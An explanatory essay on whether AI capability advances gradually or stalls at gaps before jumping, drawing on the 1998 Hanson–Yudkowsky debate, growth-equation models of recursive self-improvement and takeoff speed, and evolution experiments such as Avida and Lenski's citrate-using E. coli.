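# Whether AI capability advances by many small useful steps or by jumps across gaps with no returns

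## The two models of progress and the terms for comparing them

People who expect artificial intelligence to surpass humans disagree about how it will do so. In one model, a continuous series of systems leads from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI whose cognitive abilities far exceed those of humans in virtually every domain. Each system is slightly better than the last, is useful to people, and helps them build the next. In the other model, researchers reach a gap where further work improves nothing until they have crossed all of it, and progress stops there, temporarily or permanently.

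The gradual model is the view that every stretch of the path to superintelligence contains small steps that are useful as soon as someone takes them. The gap model is the view that some stretch contains no such steps, so progress stalls there and resumes only if someone crosses it. Forecasters can reasonably rely on past trends if the gradual model is right, but if the gap model is right, a trend may hold for years and then stop.

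### The exchange of September 1998

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea of a technological singularity for much of that September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technological optimists. In a neighbouring thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own code and so gets better at rewriting it. Robin Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, doubted that such a program would take off as Yudkowsky expected.

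Hanson (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, asked what the forecast of very fast growth was based on, if not other cases of growing intelligence. He thought those cases were evidence against it. A smarter creature can make any given improvement more easily, but it has already made the large, easy ones. Growth is also social, in that a whole economy improves together. And large, easy improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones accumulating.

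Yudkowsky (1998) replied that nature contains no self-enhancing intelligence that could serve as a comparison. He expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In his view, an added increment of intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to produce the next increment or does not, and slow improvement would happen only where humans stepped in or added computing power. He also saw the history of AI as a few big wins among many failures. The five wins he named were the speech system HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy program Copycat, and EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for revising its own rules of thumb. He thought evolution also looked like long stability broken by sudden leaps.

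Two days later Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, proposed a test. If half a dozen insights account for most progress in AI, they should fit on a single short page, and a newcomer who understood that page should be able to program AI about as well as the experts. This doesn't happen, which suggested to him that the field depends on many small insights that take years to learn. Yudkowsky (1998) replied by stating each of his five insights in a sentence, and added that general relativity also fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. His reply answers Hanson only in part. It shows that a large idea can be stated briefly, but Hanson had asked whether a reader of the page could do the work, and Yudkowsky granted that a science with large ideas also contains many more small ones.

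By the end of the month the argument had narrowed. Hanson now pictured an AI with a list of ideas for improving itself. It gets through each idea faster as it improves, but it has tried the promising ones first, so each later success takes more trials and labour. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI big wins*, accepted this for any single level of intelligence but thought the succession of levels was what mattered, since the key steps would probably be changes of basic architecture. Hanson (1998), in the same thread, replied that programmers try their best ideas for architecture first as well. Yudkowsky then said he had meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, because it could draw up a new list after each jump in intelligence. A day later, Hanson (1998), who also remarked that the two of them seemed to be going in circles, granted this but pointed out that other familiar processes of growing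 intelligence also involve adding and re-ranking ideas, and that they have rarely grown faster than exponentially.

Yudkowsky attributed the steadiness of human progress to the variety of minds in a society. Bottlenecks don't last because a genius eventually comes along, and breakthroughs don't keep compounding because geniuses pass their prime. A lone AI would lack that variety. This argument has some force for a single program that rewrites itself, but much less for a field in which thousands of people and many different AI systems work side by side, which is how AI has developed.

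### Returns, gaps and stalls

Much of this argument was about returns. Yudkowsky (2013) later proposed, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, that each side write down its return-on-investment curve so that everyone could see which versions of a view historical evidence had already refuted.

A system's capability level is its score on a stated measure, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly. The return is the gain in capability or usefulness from one more unit of research effort or computing power. A gap is a range of capability levels over which returns are zero or nearly zero.

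A footbridge is a useful intermediate step between no bridge and a motorway bridge, because people can cross it and their tolls help pay for something wider. Half a bridge may cost more than the footbridge, but nobody can cross it. The research group AI Impacts gives another example, half a word processor, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, its review of the arguments for sudden progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can. Whether half a word processor is useful depends on how it is divided, since half the code will not run but a version with half the features is a good product.

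Returns also depend on the measure. AI Impacts mentions boats that improve steadily until one of them can reach the next island. Each month of work yields a return in miles of range, but none in islands visited until the last month.

Yudkowsky pictured the problem in 1998 as a ladder. Each rung lengthens the climber's arms, quickly at first and then by less and less. A climber who still cannot reach the next rung after a few tries will almost certainly never reach it, and hangs there until a human comes along to give a boost. Yudkowsky had also written the growth of a self-improving AI as y′ = P(y), where the level y already reached sets the rate of further progress. In that notation the climber hangs where P(y) falls to about zero. (He offered the equation only to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and said he would bet all his worldly possessions against a real AI following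 it.)

A stall is a period in which measured capability barely rises, whatever the cause. A gap causes a stall because people keep working but their work brings no returns. Capability can also stall because effort, computing power or data has stopped growing, but this kind of stall, called an input stall, is not evidence of a gap.

A jump is a gain in one step that would have taken many years at the previous rate. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity and measures its size in years of past progress on a stated metric. For instance, it finds a discontinuity of a little over five years in the ratings of chess programs in 2007. It excludes the first appearance of a thing because going from no scooters to one scooter, for example, counts as infinitely many years of progress but is uninteresting.

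A gap does not have to end in a jump. A bridge is of no use to travellers during the years it takes to build, but if it is narrow and a ferry already carries the traffic, its opening leaves them only slightly better off. A jump requires a further condition. Returns after the gap may be high, so that a little more effort brings a large gain, or there may be an overhang, a stock of unused inputs, such as computing power, that a new idea can use at once.

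AI Impacts discusses an argument of the second sort. Searching for a good AI design probably takes much more computation than training one system, and training takes much more than running it. Whoever completes the search will therefore have the hardware to run vast numbers of copies. AI Impacts replies that the copies would only replace slightly worse software on the same machines. This reply is good if there is no gap, but it is weaker after one, because the older software was developed before the gap was crossed and may be much worse.

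These possibilities give four cases.

| Case | Course of measured capability while effort continues |
|---|---|
| No gap | Keeps rising, at a steady or an increasing rate |
| A gap, then ordinary progress | Goes flat, then rises again at something like the old rate |
| A gap, then a jump | Goes flat, then gains many years' worth of progress in one step |
| A gap that nobody crosses | Goes flat and stays flat |

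While the curve is flat, nobody can tell from the curve alone whether ordinary progress, a jump or nothing at all will follow.

### Continuous, fast and soon

None of the four cases implies a date, and even progress without a gap can be very fast. Whether progress is continuous, whether it is fast and whether it comes soon are separate questions, though discussions of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, often merge them. AI Impacts observes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI, would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step comes only a little faster than the last, though the whole process might be extremely fast. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, likewise distinguishes the sudden emergence of AGI from explosive growth in its abilities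 afterwards.

How soon AGI arrives is also a separate question from how gradually AI advances. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, point out that AGI could arrive soon and the path from there to superintelligence could still be gradual. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* treats that combination as possibly the best one to hope for.

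The standard definitions of takeoff speed measure different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used elapsed time. As AI Impacts summarizes his definitions, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, used economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is a little under 3 percent growth a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI will come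 first and will already change the economy a great deal.

In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complains that people hear "slow" as "later", when a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner because AI speeds up AI development along the way. Raemon prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff. "Continuous takeoff", a common substitute, is also a poor name if it is meant to say that the future will resemble the past. Nobody can reliably extrapolate an S-shaped curve before it bends, even though it is continuous, and a staircase with equal steps is easy to extrapolate after the first few despite its discontinuities.

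*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a weakness in Christiano's test. AI can improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until very late. Suppose the AI part of the economy grows fourfold every year while the rest stays at 1. The first one-year doubling of output begins when the AI part reaches 0.5, because the total then goes from 1.5 to 3. Four years earlier, the AI part was negligible and the total was about 1. Output therefore grew by only half in the four years before the one-year doubling, so no four-year doubling came first, and a smooth process fails the test. The test is still useful for showing where people differ. Yudkowsky, for example, is willing to argue that no four-year doubling will come first. He expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone.

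### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. High scores may not carry over to real work because developers sometimes optimise models for the test, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* warns. Benchmarks can also make progress appear to stall when it hasn't. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent by 2024. As scores approach the maximum, the curve has to flatten even if the models keep improving.

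Training compute is the total computation used to produce a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. For leading models, it has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues.

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates inputs such as training compute to a model's loss, the error that training reduces. The usual form is a power law, L = aC^(−b), in which every doubling of compute C cuts the loss L by the same fraction. With b = 0.05, for example, each doubling cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent. The formula predicts loss but not usefulness. Loss can fall steadily while some valuable task stays out of reach, so a scaling law can hold even across a gap with no returns.

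## How the pattern of returns sets the time needed to cross

One short equation shows how much a stretch of low returns can cost. Let A be the capability of the best AI system on some fixed measure, and suppose that its growth depends only on the level it has already reached:

dA/dt = f(A)

This is Yudkowsky's y′ = P(y) in the notation that later writers use. While research effort stays constant, f(A) is high where returns are high and low where they are low. At a rate of f(A) levels per year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these small times from the starting level to the target gives the crossing time:

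T = ∫ dA/f(A)

Because f is in the denominator, the total time depends most on the stretches where returns are lowest. If returns on a stretch fall to a hundredth, it takes a hundred times as long, but a hundredfold rise can save no more than the time the stretch originally took, which may have been short.

Suppose that ten levels lie between current AI and superintelligence. (The numbers here are illustrative.) On an even path, f = 1 at every level and the crossing takes 10 years. On an uneven path, f = 2 at nine levels and 0.05 at the other. The nine fast levels take 4.5 years in total and the slow one takes 20, so the crossing takes 24.5 years. This is longer than on the even path, even though the average f is higher, at about 1.8. Similarly, a ten-kilometre drive takes 10 minutes at a steady 60 km/h, but 24.5 minutes if nine kilometres are driven at 120 km/h and one at 3 km/h.

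The weak level alone takes 20 years, so no improvement on the nine good levels can bring the total below that. Doubling the return at the weak level, from 0.05 to 0.1, saves 10 years. The width of the weak stretch matters as much as its depth. If returns fell to 0.05 over only a tenth of a level, the uneven path would take just under 7 years, less than the even one.

### Returns of exactly zero

The crossing time grows without limit as f at the weak level approaches zero. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) therefore requires f(A) to stay above zero at every point from the start upwards. He calls this the positivity condition, and a true gap violates it.

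Ord also finds that small irregularities in f don't usually change the kind of growth that results, and that fast growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others, as long as f never reaches zero. This is right for his question of whether capability eventually grows without bound. But if the question is whether the crossing takes ten years or twenty-five, one weak level may be the most important fact about the path.

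In this equation, a gap is permanent. Growth depends only on A, and where f(A) = 0, A stops changing, so growth stays at zero. In the gap model, however, a stall can end, so something must change during the stall without showing up in A. That can be unfinished work, like the piers of a bridge that carries no traffic yet, or help from outside.

Suppose that human researchers add a constant 0.45 levels a year to whatever AI contributes. Progress through the weak level then rises from 0.05 to 0.5 levels a year, so that level takes 2 years, and the nine good levels together take about 3.7 years. The uneven path now takes about 5.7 years instead of 24.5. The even path takes 6.9 years instead of 10, so the uneven path is now quicker.

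How reassuring this is depends on why returns were low. If AI at that level is bad at improving AI, people can still improve it enough to cross the gap. But the gap model is the stronger claim that no small change to the system, by anyone, makes it better. In that case the human contribution falls to zero along with AI's, and the push of 0.45 isn't available where it would matter most.

Progress by small steps can look like a gap when only one input is measured. *The Curve of Capability* compares two board games. Chess programs gain about the same number of rating points from every doubling of computing power. But in the 1990s and early 2000s, the strongest Go programs relied on hand-coded knowledge, and some gained nothing from a faster processor. Then programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many ways the game could continue. Measuring only the returns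 on computing power would have shown a gap, which work on algorithms closed.

### When AI does the research

So far the equation doesn't specify who does the research. Once AI does it, each gain in capability also changes the research effort behind the next gain. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much extra thinking power an AI gets by using its thinking power to build a larger, faster or better-designed AI. He borrows the letter k from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to.

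If k is below one, the process dies out. Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work invested. If it invests 1,000 units of work, it gains about 6.908 units, and adding those to the next round raises the gain only to 6.915. The round after that raises it by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. If k is slightly above one, AI speeds up growth gradually, as compounding does across a whole economy, which is roughly the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is far above one and AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories, its capability grows explosively.

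Yudkowsky had already argued on 1 December 2008 that the moderate case is very unlikely. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises his argument as a claim about any process that is good at developing other processes. Turned on itself, such a process should either go flat or explode rather than progress at a human pace. Similarly, the interest on a bond stays the same each year if the investor spends it, but grows exponentially if the investor uses it to buy more bonds. People have made computer chips improve exponentially with brains that stayed the same, and Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if the curve kept its shape once the improving computers did the research. Progress would stay moderate only if returns diminished at exactly the rate needed to cancel the acceleration.

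The usual formula in economics, f(A) = cA^r, makes this claim precise. When r is below one, capability grows more slowly than an exponential. When r is above one, capability goes to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Growth is exponential only when r is exactly one, a case that Ord notes economists call a knife-edge. The crossing-time integral gives the following times for c = 1, starting at A = 1, again only as an illustration.

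| Exponent r | Years to reach A = 100 | Years to reach A = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 999,999 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

At r = 0.5, progress slows in percentage terms but continues, covering a hundredfold range in 18 years. Over that range, crossing times vary continuously with r from a century down to a year, so a moderate time does not depend on an exact value of r. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger over a millionfold range. Exponents from 0.8 to 1 give crossing times from 74 years down to 14, but an exponent of 0.5 gives two thousand years and 1.5 gives two years. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far AI has to advance by itself, which the argument does not specify.

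Critics at the time raised a different objection, that an exponential can grow at any rate and no line separates fast from slow. This is also true of curves that end in a singularity. With r = 2 and c = 0.02, capability takes about 25 years to double and about 50 years to rise a hundredfold.

Yudkowsky's defence was that human timescales are a small part of all possible timescales, so a self-improving AI would almost certainly be far slower or far faster. That would be a good argument if all values of c were equally likely. But people build the first such systems at a human pace, and they keep working as AI takes over more of the job. If people contribute 1 level a year and AI contributes 0.1 × A, then AI supplies one eleventh of the progress at A = 1, half at A = 10 and ten elevenths at A = 100. Progress therefore starts near the human pace and speeds up as A rises, with no level at which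 the self-improvement loop suddenly starts.

In 2013 Yudkowsky predicted "bottleneck or breakthrough" only for a mind without outside help. He thought human computer scientists might have to keep improving AI until it could do computer science about as well as they do, since mice would struggle to do better than chance at redesigning mice. On that view, AI contributes almost nothing to its own improvement until it reaches a threshold. This now looks doubtful, because AI already does small parts of the work. Ord's examples include writing code for new AI systems and finding a more efficient way to multiply matrices.

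### The time each round takes

Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison also shows why k alone does not determine the pace. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose this slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear only after a delay. Yudkowsky explains that if all of them had appeared promptly, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

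The same applies to research when its returns are reinvested. Yudkowsky remarks that an investment that returns 100-fold in a year is far worse than one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If reinvested every hour, the second investment grows about 6,300-fold in a year.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time and puts it at the centre of his analysis. He replaces continuous growth with rounds, in each of which AI improves its successor:

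A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, cannot add up to infinity. With f = A², for example, continuous growth reaches a singularity, but growth in rounds of fixed length is doubly exponential, which is extremely fast but never infinite. For a singularity, the rounds must shorten quickly enough that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

Ord borrows an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined computers doing the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings are complete after 4 years. Ord proves that larger gains per round cannot compensate for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. If the nth round takes 1/n years, no singularity follows even when every round multiplies A by 2^A. But a singularity does follow if the nth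 round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, even when that round adds just 1/n to A.

He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, within seconds. But designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. The very short loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at AI research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

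With a minimum generation time, progress follows a course that fits neither of Yudkowsky's alternatives. If each round improves AI by a fixed proportion, the rounds shorten as AI takes over the research, and growth speeds up from an exponential at human speed to a much faster one at machine speed. It stays exponential for a while and then levels off near some ceiling. Ord finds this quite plausible. But it relies on each round's gain staying proportional to A, which is the old condition r = 1 in another form, so he has weakened the 2008 argument without refuting it. He also doesn't think the moderate course would be safe. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the human-only rate.

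Shorter rounds also help with weak stretches. In the example with ten levels, f = 0.05 could mean that each round takes a year and gains 0.05 of a level, so the weak level takes 20 rounds, or 20 years. If each round takes a month, the weak level takes 20 months. But if each round gains nothing, AI makes no progress however short the rounds are.

Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on f over its whole range, as Ord stresses. Present growth rates cover only part of that range, so they neither confirm nor exclude a singularity, though rising returns are some evidence for one. They also cannot show whether a gap lies ahead, because returns could be high at the first four levels and absent at the fifth.

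### What estimates from smooth models leave out

Economists have tried to estimate whether AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares how fast AI software improves with how fast the research effort behind it grows. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles around every six months and concludes that software probably improves faster than the required effort grows. If so, AI that can do all AI research could keep accelerating progress even if the stock of computers stayed fixed.

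Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the standard models let quantity substitute for quality. They imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that complement one another and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability, used more narrowly here than elsewhere, is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

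Improvements in efficiency and capability cannot substitute for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster, but the remaining tasks still depend on people. Greater capability alone lets AI do more kinds of task, but a fixed amount of computing power must be divided among them, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

Tadepalli estimates a return for each margin, and both must exceed one for progress to keep accelerating with fixed computing power and a fixed human staff. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates it at 1.07, so doubling the effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling.

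For capability, Tadepalli starts from the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli combines this with data on how long the tasks in METR's suite take people, assumes that research work follows the same pattern, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans. The remaining human tasks limit research output, and the capability return, which counts doublings of that limit, is 3.45.

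Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli therefore drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability return did in 37 percent, only the efficiency return did in 7 percent, and neither did in 7 percent.

The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, which is thin. Tadepalli says plainly that it is not the probability of an explosion. One source implies that efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year. Another, based on retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, puts growth at only about 2.6-fold over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, excluding gains that depend on scale. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty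 about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

The more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Even this result depends on the model, which omits computing power for experiments, something that could be a serious bottleneck. The model also treats growth as continuous, so a self-sustaining acceleration always ends in a singularity. Ord's results imply that it would not necessarily do so if each round took some minimum time.

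In every draw, Tadepalli gives each margin a constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 percent rise in the level of technology always improves it by the same percentage, however far AI has advanced. This is the most important assumption for choosing between the gradual and the gap model. Any positive amount of research produces some progress, and people always supply a positive amount, so the positivity condition holds in all 200,000 draws. In the 51 percent without a self-sustaining acceleration, progress slows down or settles at a steady rate, and none of these draws contains a gap. Forethought likewise assumes in its analysis that certain variables grow continuously, though it grants that in reality they should grow in small steps.

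This is a reasonable simplification for the range that AI has already covered, but growth rates from that range cannot show whether it holds for the range ahead. Flat stretches are also not rare in computing. Forethought cites a survey of how the efficiency of algorithms on very large datasets changed over several decades, covering algorithms in general and not only those in AI. Close to half of the classes of algorithm barely improved. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and about a quarter in under a year. Some of the flat classes may already have been near their best possible form, or may have attracted little effort, so the survey is not a count of gaps. Still, a forecaster who fitted one constant rate to all the classes would have been badly wrong about nearly half of them.

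Much recent AI progress relies on training with tasks whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that AI may hit a flat stretch, where performance plateaus, on tasks without such a check. Even unlimited efficiency might then leave AI less capable than people at some kinds of work.

Tadepalli's formulas show how much such a plateau would limit research output. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and never learns the other half. Unlimited computing power would then raise output to about 6 times what people achieve alone, under the baseline assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another. If AI plateaus at 90 percent of tasks instead, the limit is about 370 times. If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, the two figures fall to 2 and 10. Researchers would therefore have far more help in crossing a late gap than an early one, provided the tasks AI can do are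 useful for finding a way across.

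## What evolution shows about steps that bring no benefit

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Its record shows how well a search with no plan or outside help gets past steps that bring no benefit.

Biologists picture this search as a walk over a fitness landscape. Every possible genome is a point on a map, and the genomes one mutation away are its neighbours. A point's height is its fitness, the number of surviving offspring that an organism with that genome leaves on average. A flat stretch is a run of equally fit neighbouring genomes, and a valley is a run of less fit genomes between two fitter ones. Both are gaps with no returns, but the first steps into a valley also reduce fitness. A real genome has thousands of neighbours, while a point on a paper map has only a few, so a valley with no way round it on the map may have one in reality.

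Selection acts only on organisms that already exist. When a mutation is useful, its carriers multiply, so the next useful mutation has more genomes in which it can occur. When a mutation has no effect on fitness, its carriers become more or less common by chance, which biologists call drift. When a mutation is harmful, its carriers leave fewer offspring than their competitors and soon die out, so a population crosses a fitness valley only if the next mutation occurs in one of the few carriers before they disappear.

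Suppose a population of one million needs mutation A and then mutation B to gain a valuable trait. B does nothing without A, and each occurs in one birth in a million. The waiting times below are rough and only show the scale.

| Effect of A alone | Typical wait until one organism has both |
|---|---|
| 10 percent more offspring | A few hundred generations |
| None | One or two thousand generations |
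| 10 percent fewer offspring | 100,000 generations |
| Death | 1,000,000 generations |

In the third case, A appears about once a generation, and each line of carriers produces about ten births before it dies out. B therefore has about ten chances per generation to appear, each with odds of one in a million. If A is fatal alone, both mutations must occur in the same birth, which happens once in a trillion births. Blind search can therefore cross a narrow valley, given time. But if the trait needs three mutations and any incomplete set is fatal, the wait rises to a trillion generations.

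### Digital organisms with and without intermediate rewards

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested what happens to an evolving population when intermediate steps bring no benefit. The experiments used Avida, a software environment in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Each program, or digital organism, has a genome built from 26 kinds of instruction. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each run began with 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor and lasted about as long as the ancestor would take to go through 16,000 generations.

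Organisms earned extra processing time by performing logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest of the nine functions, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The instruction set contains only one logic operation, NAND ("not and"). EQU needs at least five NANDs, along with other instructions that read, move and output the strings in the right order. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's processing time by 32, while each of the eight simpler functions multiplied it by 2 to 16.

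When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. None of the 50 populations rewarded only for EQU evolved it, even though they tried more genomes on average, about 21 million against 12 million. Removing the smaller rewards clearly made EQU much harder to evolve, but it may still have been possible, since zero successes in 50 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 percent per run.

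The experimenters also removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, running ten populations under each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when all the functions were rewarded, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. No single intermediate function was necessary, because the populations could reach EQU by many routes. This counts somewhat against the gap model, which requires more than one missing step. A search that can try several routes will succeed unless all of them lack useful steps at the same stage.

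Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population mutation by mutation. Its line of descent reached EQU at the 111th step. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two reduced it by more than half. One of these destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, and only two organisms ever carried the resulting genome. The next mutation produced EQU, so the deep drop in fitness lasted only one step. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that could perform EQU, it could no longer do so, which showed that the mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome.

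In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation immediately before it was harmful, and in three of those five EQU depended on that mutation. Evolution can therefore produce a feature even when some of the steps toward it bring no benefit, but only if the beneficial steps are close enough together for chance to produce the ones in between.

The final mutation in the traced population also produced a jump, raising processing time about eightfold. It added EQU, worth a factor of 32, but destroyed another function worth a factor of 4. EQU relied on 35 instructions, 22 of which the organism also needed for simpler functions. Someone who measured only EQU would have recorded nothing for 110 steps and then complete success, even though processing time had risen many times along the way. A large jump can therefore follow a long series of useful steps, with no stall before it.

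Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly such simpler functions. That reply is fair for biology, but the experiment can show only a limited amount about AI because the researchers chose which functions to reward. Their results show how much intermediate rewards matter, but not whether the path to superintelligence has them.

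### Bacteria that learned to use citrate

In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor and let natural selection act on their mutations. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* describes this long-term experiment, in which researchers move the bacteria into fresh broth every day and, every 500 generations, freeze samples that they can later revive.

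The broth contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists partly define the species by this inability. A mutant that could feed on it would have a large food supply to itself. Blount, Borland and Lenski used the experiment to test how much evolution depends on accidents in a population's history in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008).

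In an evolution experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, none could use citrate for about 31,000 generations. Then a variant that could use it very weakly appeared in one population. Soon after generation 33,000, strong citrate users had become the majority in that population, which had grown several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the ability took 15 years to appear and that, after 30 years, it had evolved in only one of the twelve populations.

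The long wait had two possible explanations. The ability to use citrate might have needed only a single, very rare mutation, or it might have needed earlier mutations to accumulate first. If it needed only the one mutation, bacteria frozen at any date should be equally likely to produce citrate users. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested this by replaying evolution from different dates. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Replays from 270 samples across the population's history produced 17 citrate-using mutants, all from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had therefore made the final step more likely, though it was still extremely rare.

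Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 samples and divided the evolution of citrate use into potentiation, actualization and refinement. Potentiation is the accumulation of mutations that bring the trait within reach, and it involved at least two. One seems to have arisen before the population split into three lineages that coexisted for thousands of generations, and another arose in the lineage that eventually evolved citrate use. In that lineage, 8 of the 37 samples replayed could produce citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two.

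Actualization, the first appearance of the trait, came from a copying error that duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. The duplication put a copy of the gene next to an existing switch that is on when oxygen is present.

The ability to grow on citrate was very weak at first. When Blount and colleagues put one copy of the new DNA arrangement into a strain that already had the preparatory mutations, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate, and then grew irregularly. The experiment moves its bacteria to fresh broth every 24 hours, so they would be moved before this growth began. Even so, the modified strain had an advantage of about 1 percent over its parent.

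During refinement, the bacteria gained more copies of the arrangement, up to nine in one sample, which made the weak trait strong. The population boom came perhaps 2,000 generations after the first weak citrate user, which had itself taken about fifteen times as long to appear.

By generation 20,000, some of the bacteria were closer to using citrate than their ancestors had been. Only the replays could reveal this progress, because a graph of citrate use shows just a gap followed by a jump.

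The preparatory mutations may well have been useful for other reasons. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* describes an early mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a different food, and later helped save the first weak citrate users from extinction. If the other preparatory steps were like this one, the bacteria never had to go through a long series of steps that brought no benefit. They kept improving in other ways until a rare rearrangement occurred. Biologists cannot yet fully explain these steps, and Leon and colleagues say it is unclear why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve.

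The length of the wait also depended on how the researchers kept the bacteria. A mutant that needs 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains little from it if it has only 24 hours. The first citrate users would probably have benefited much more from a slower schedule, so the 31,000 generations are a poor guide to how long such a step takes in general.

### From chimpanzees to humans

The best-known evolutionary argument for a jump in AI capability is based on the origin of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees diverged a few million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms, and still share most of their genetic material. Yet humans build cities and spacecraft, and chimpanzees do nothing comparable. If a modest change to a primate brain had such a large effect, a modest change to an AI system might too.

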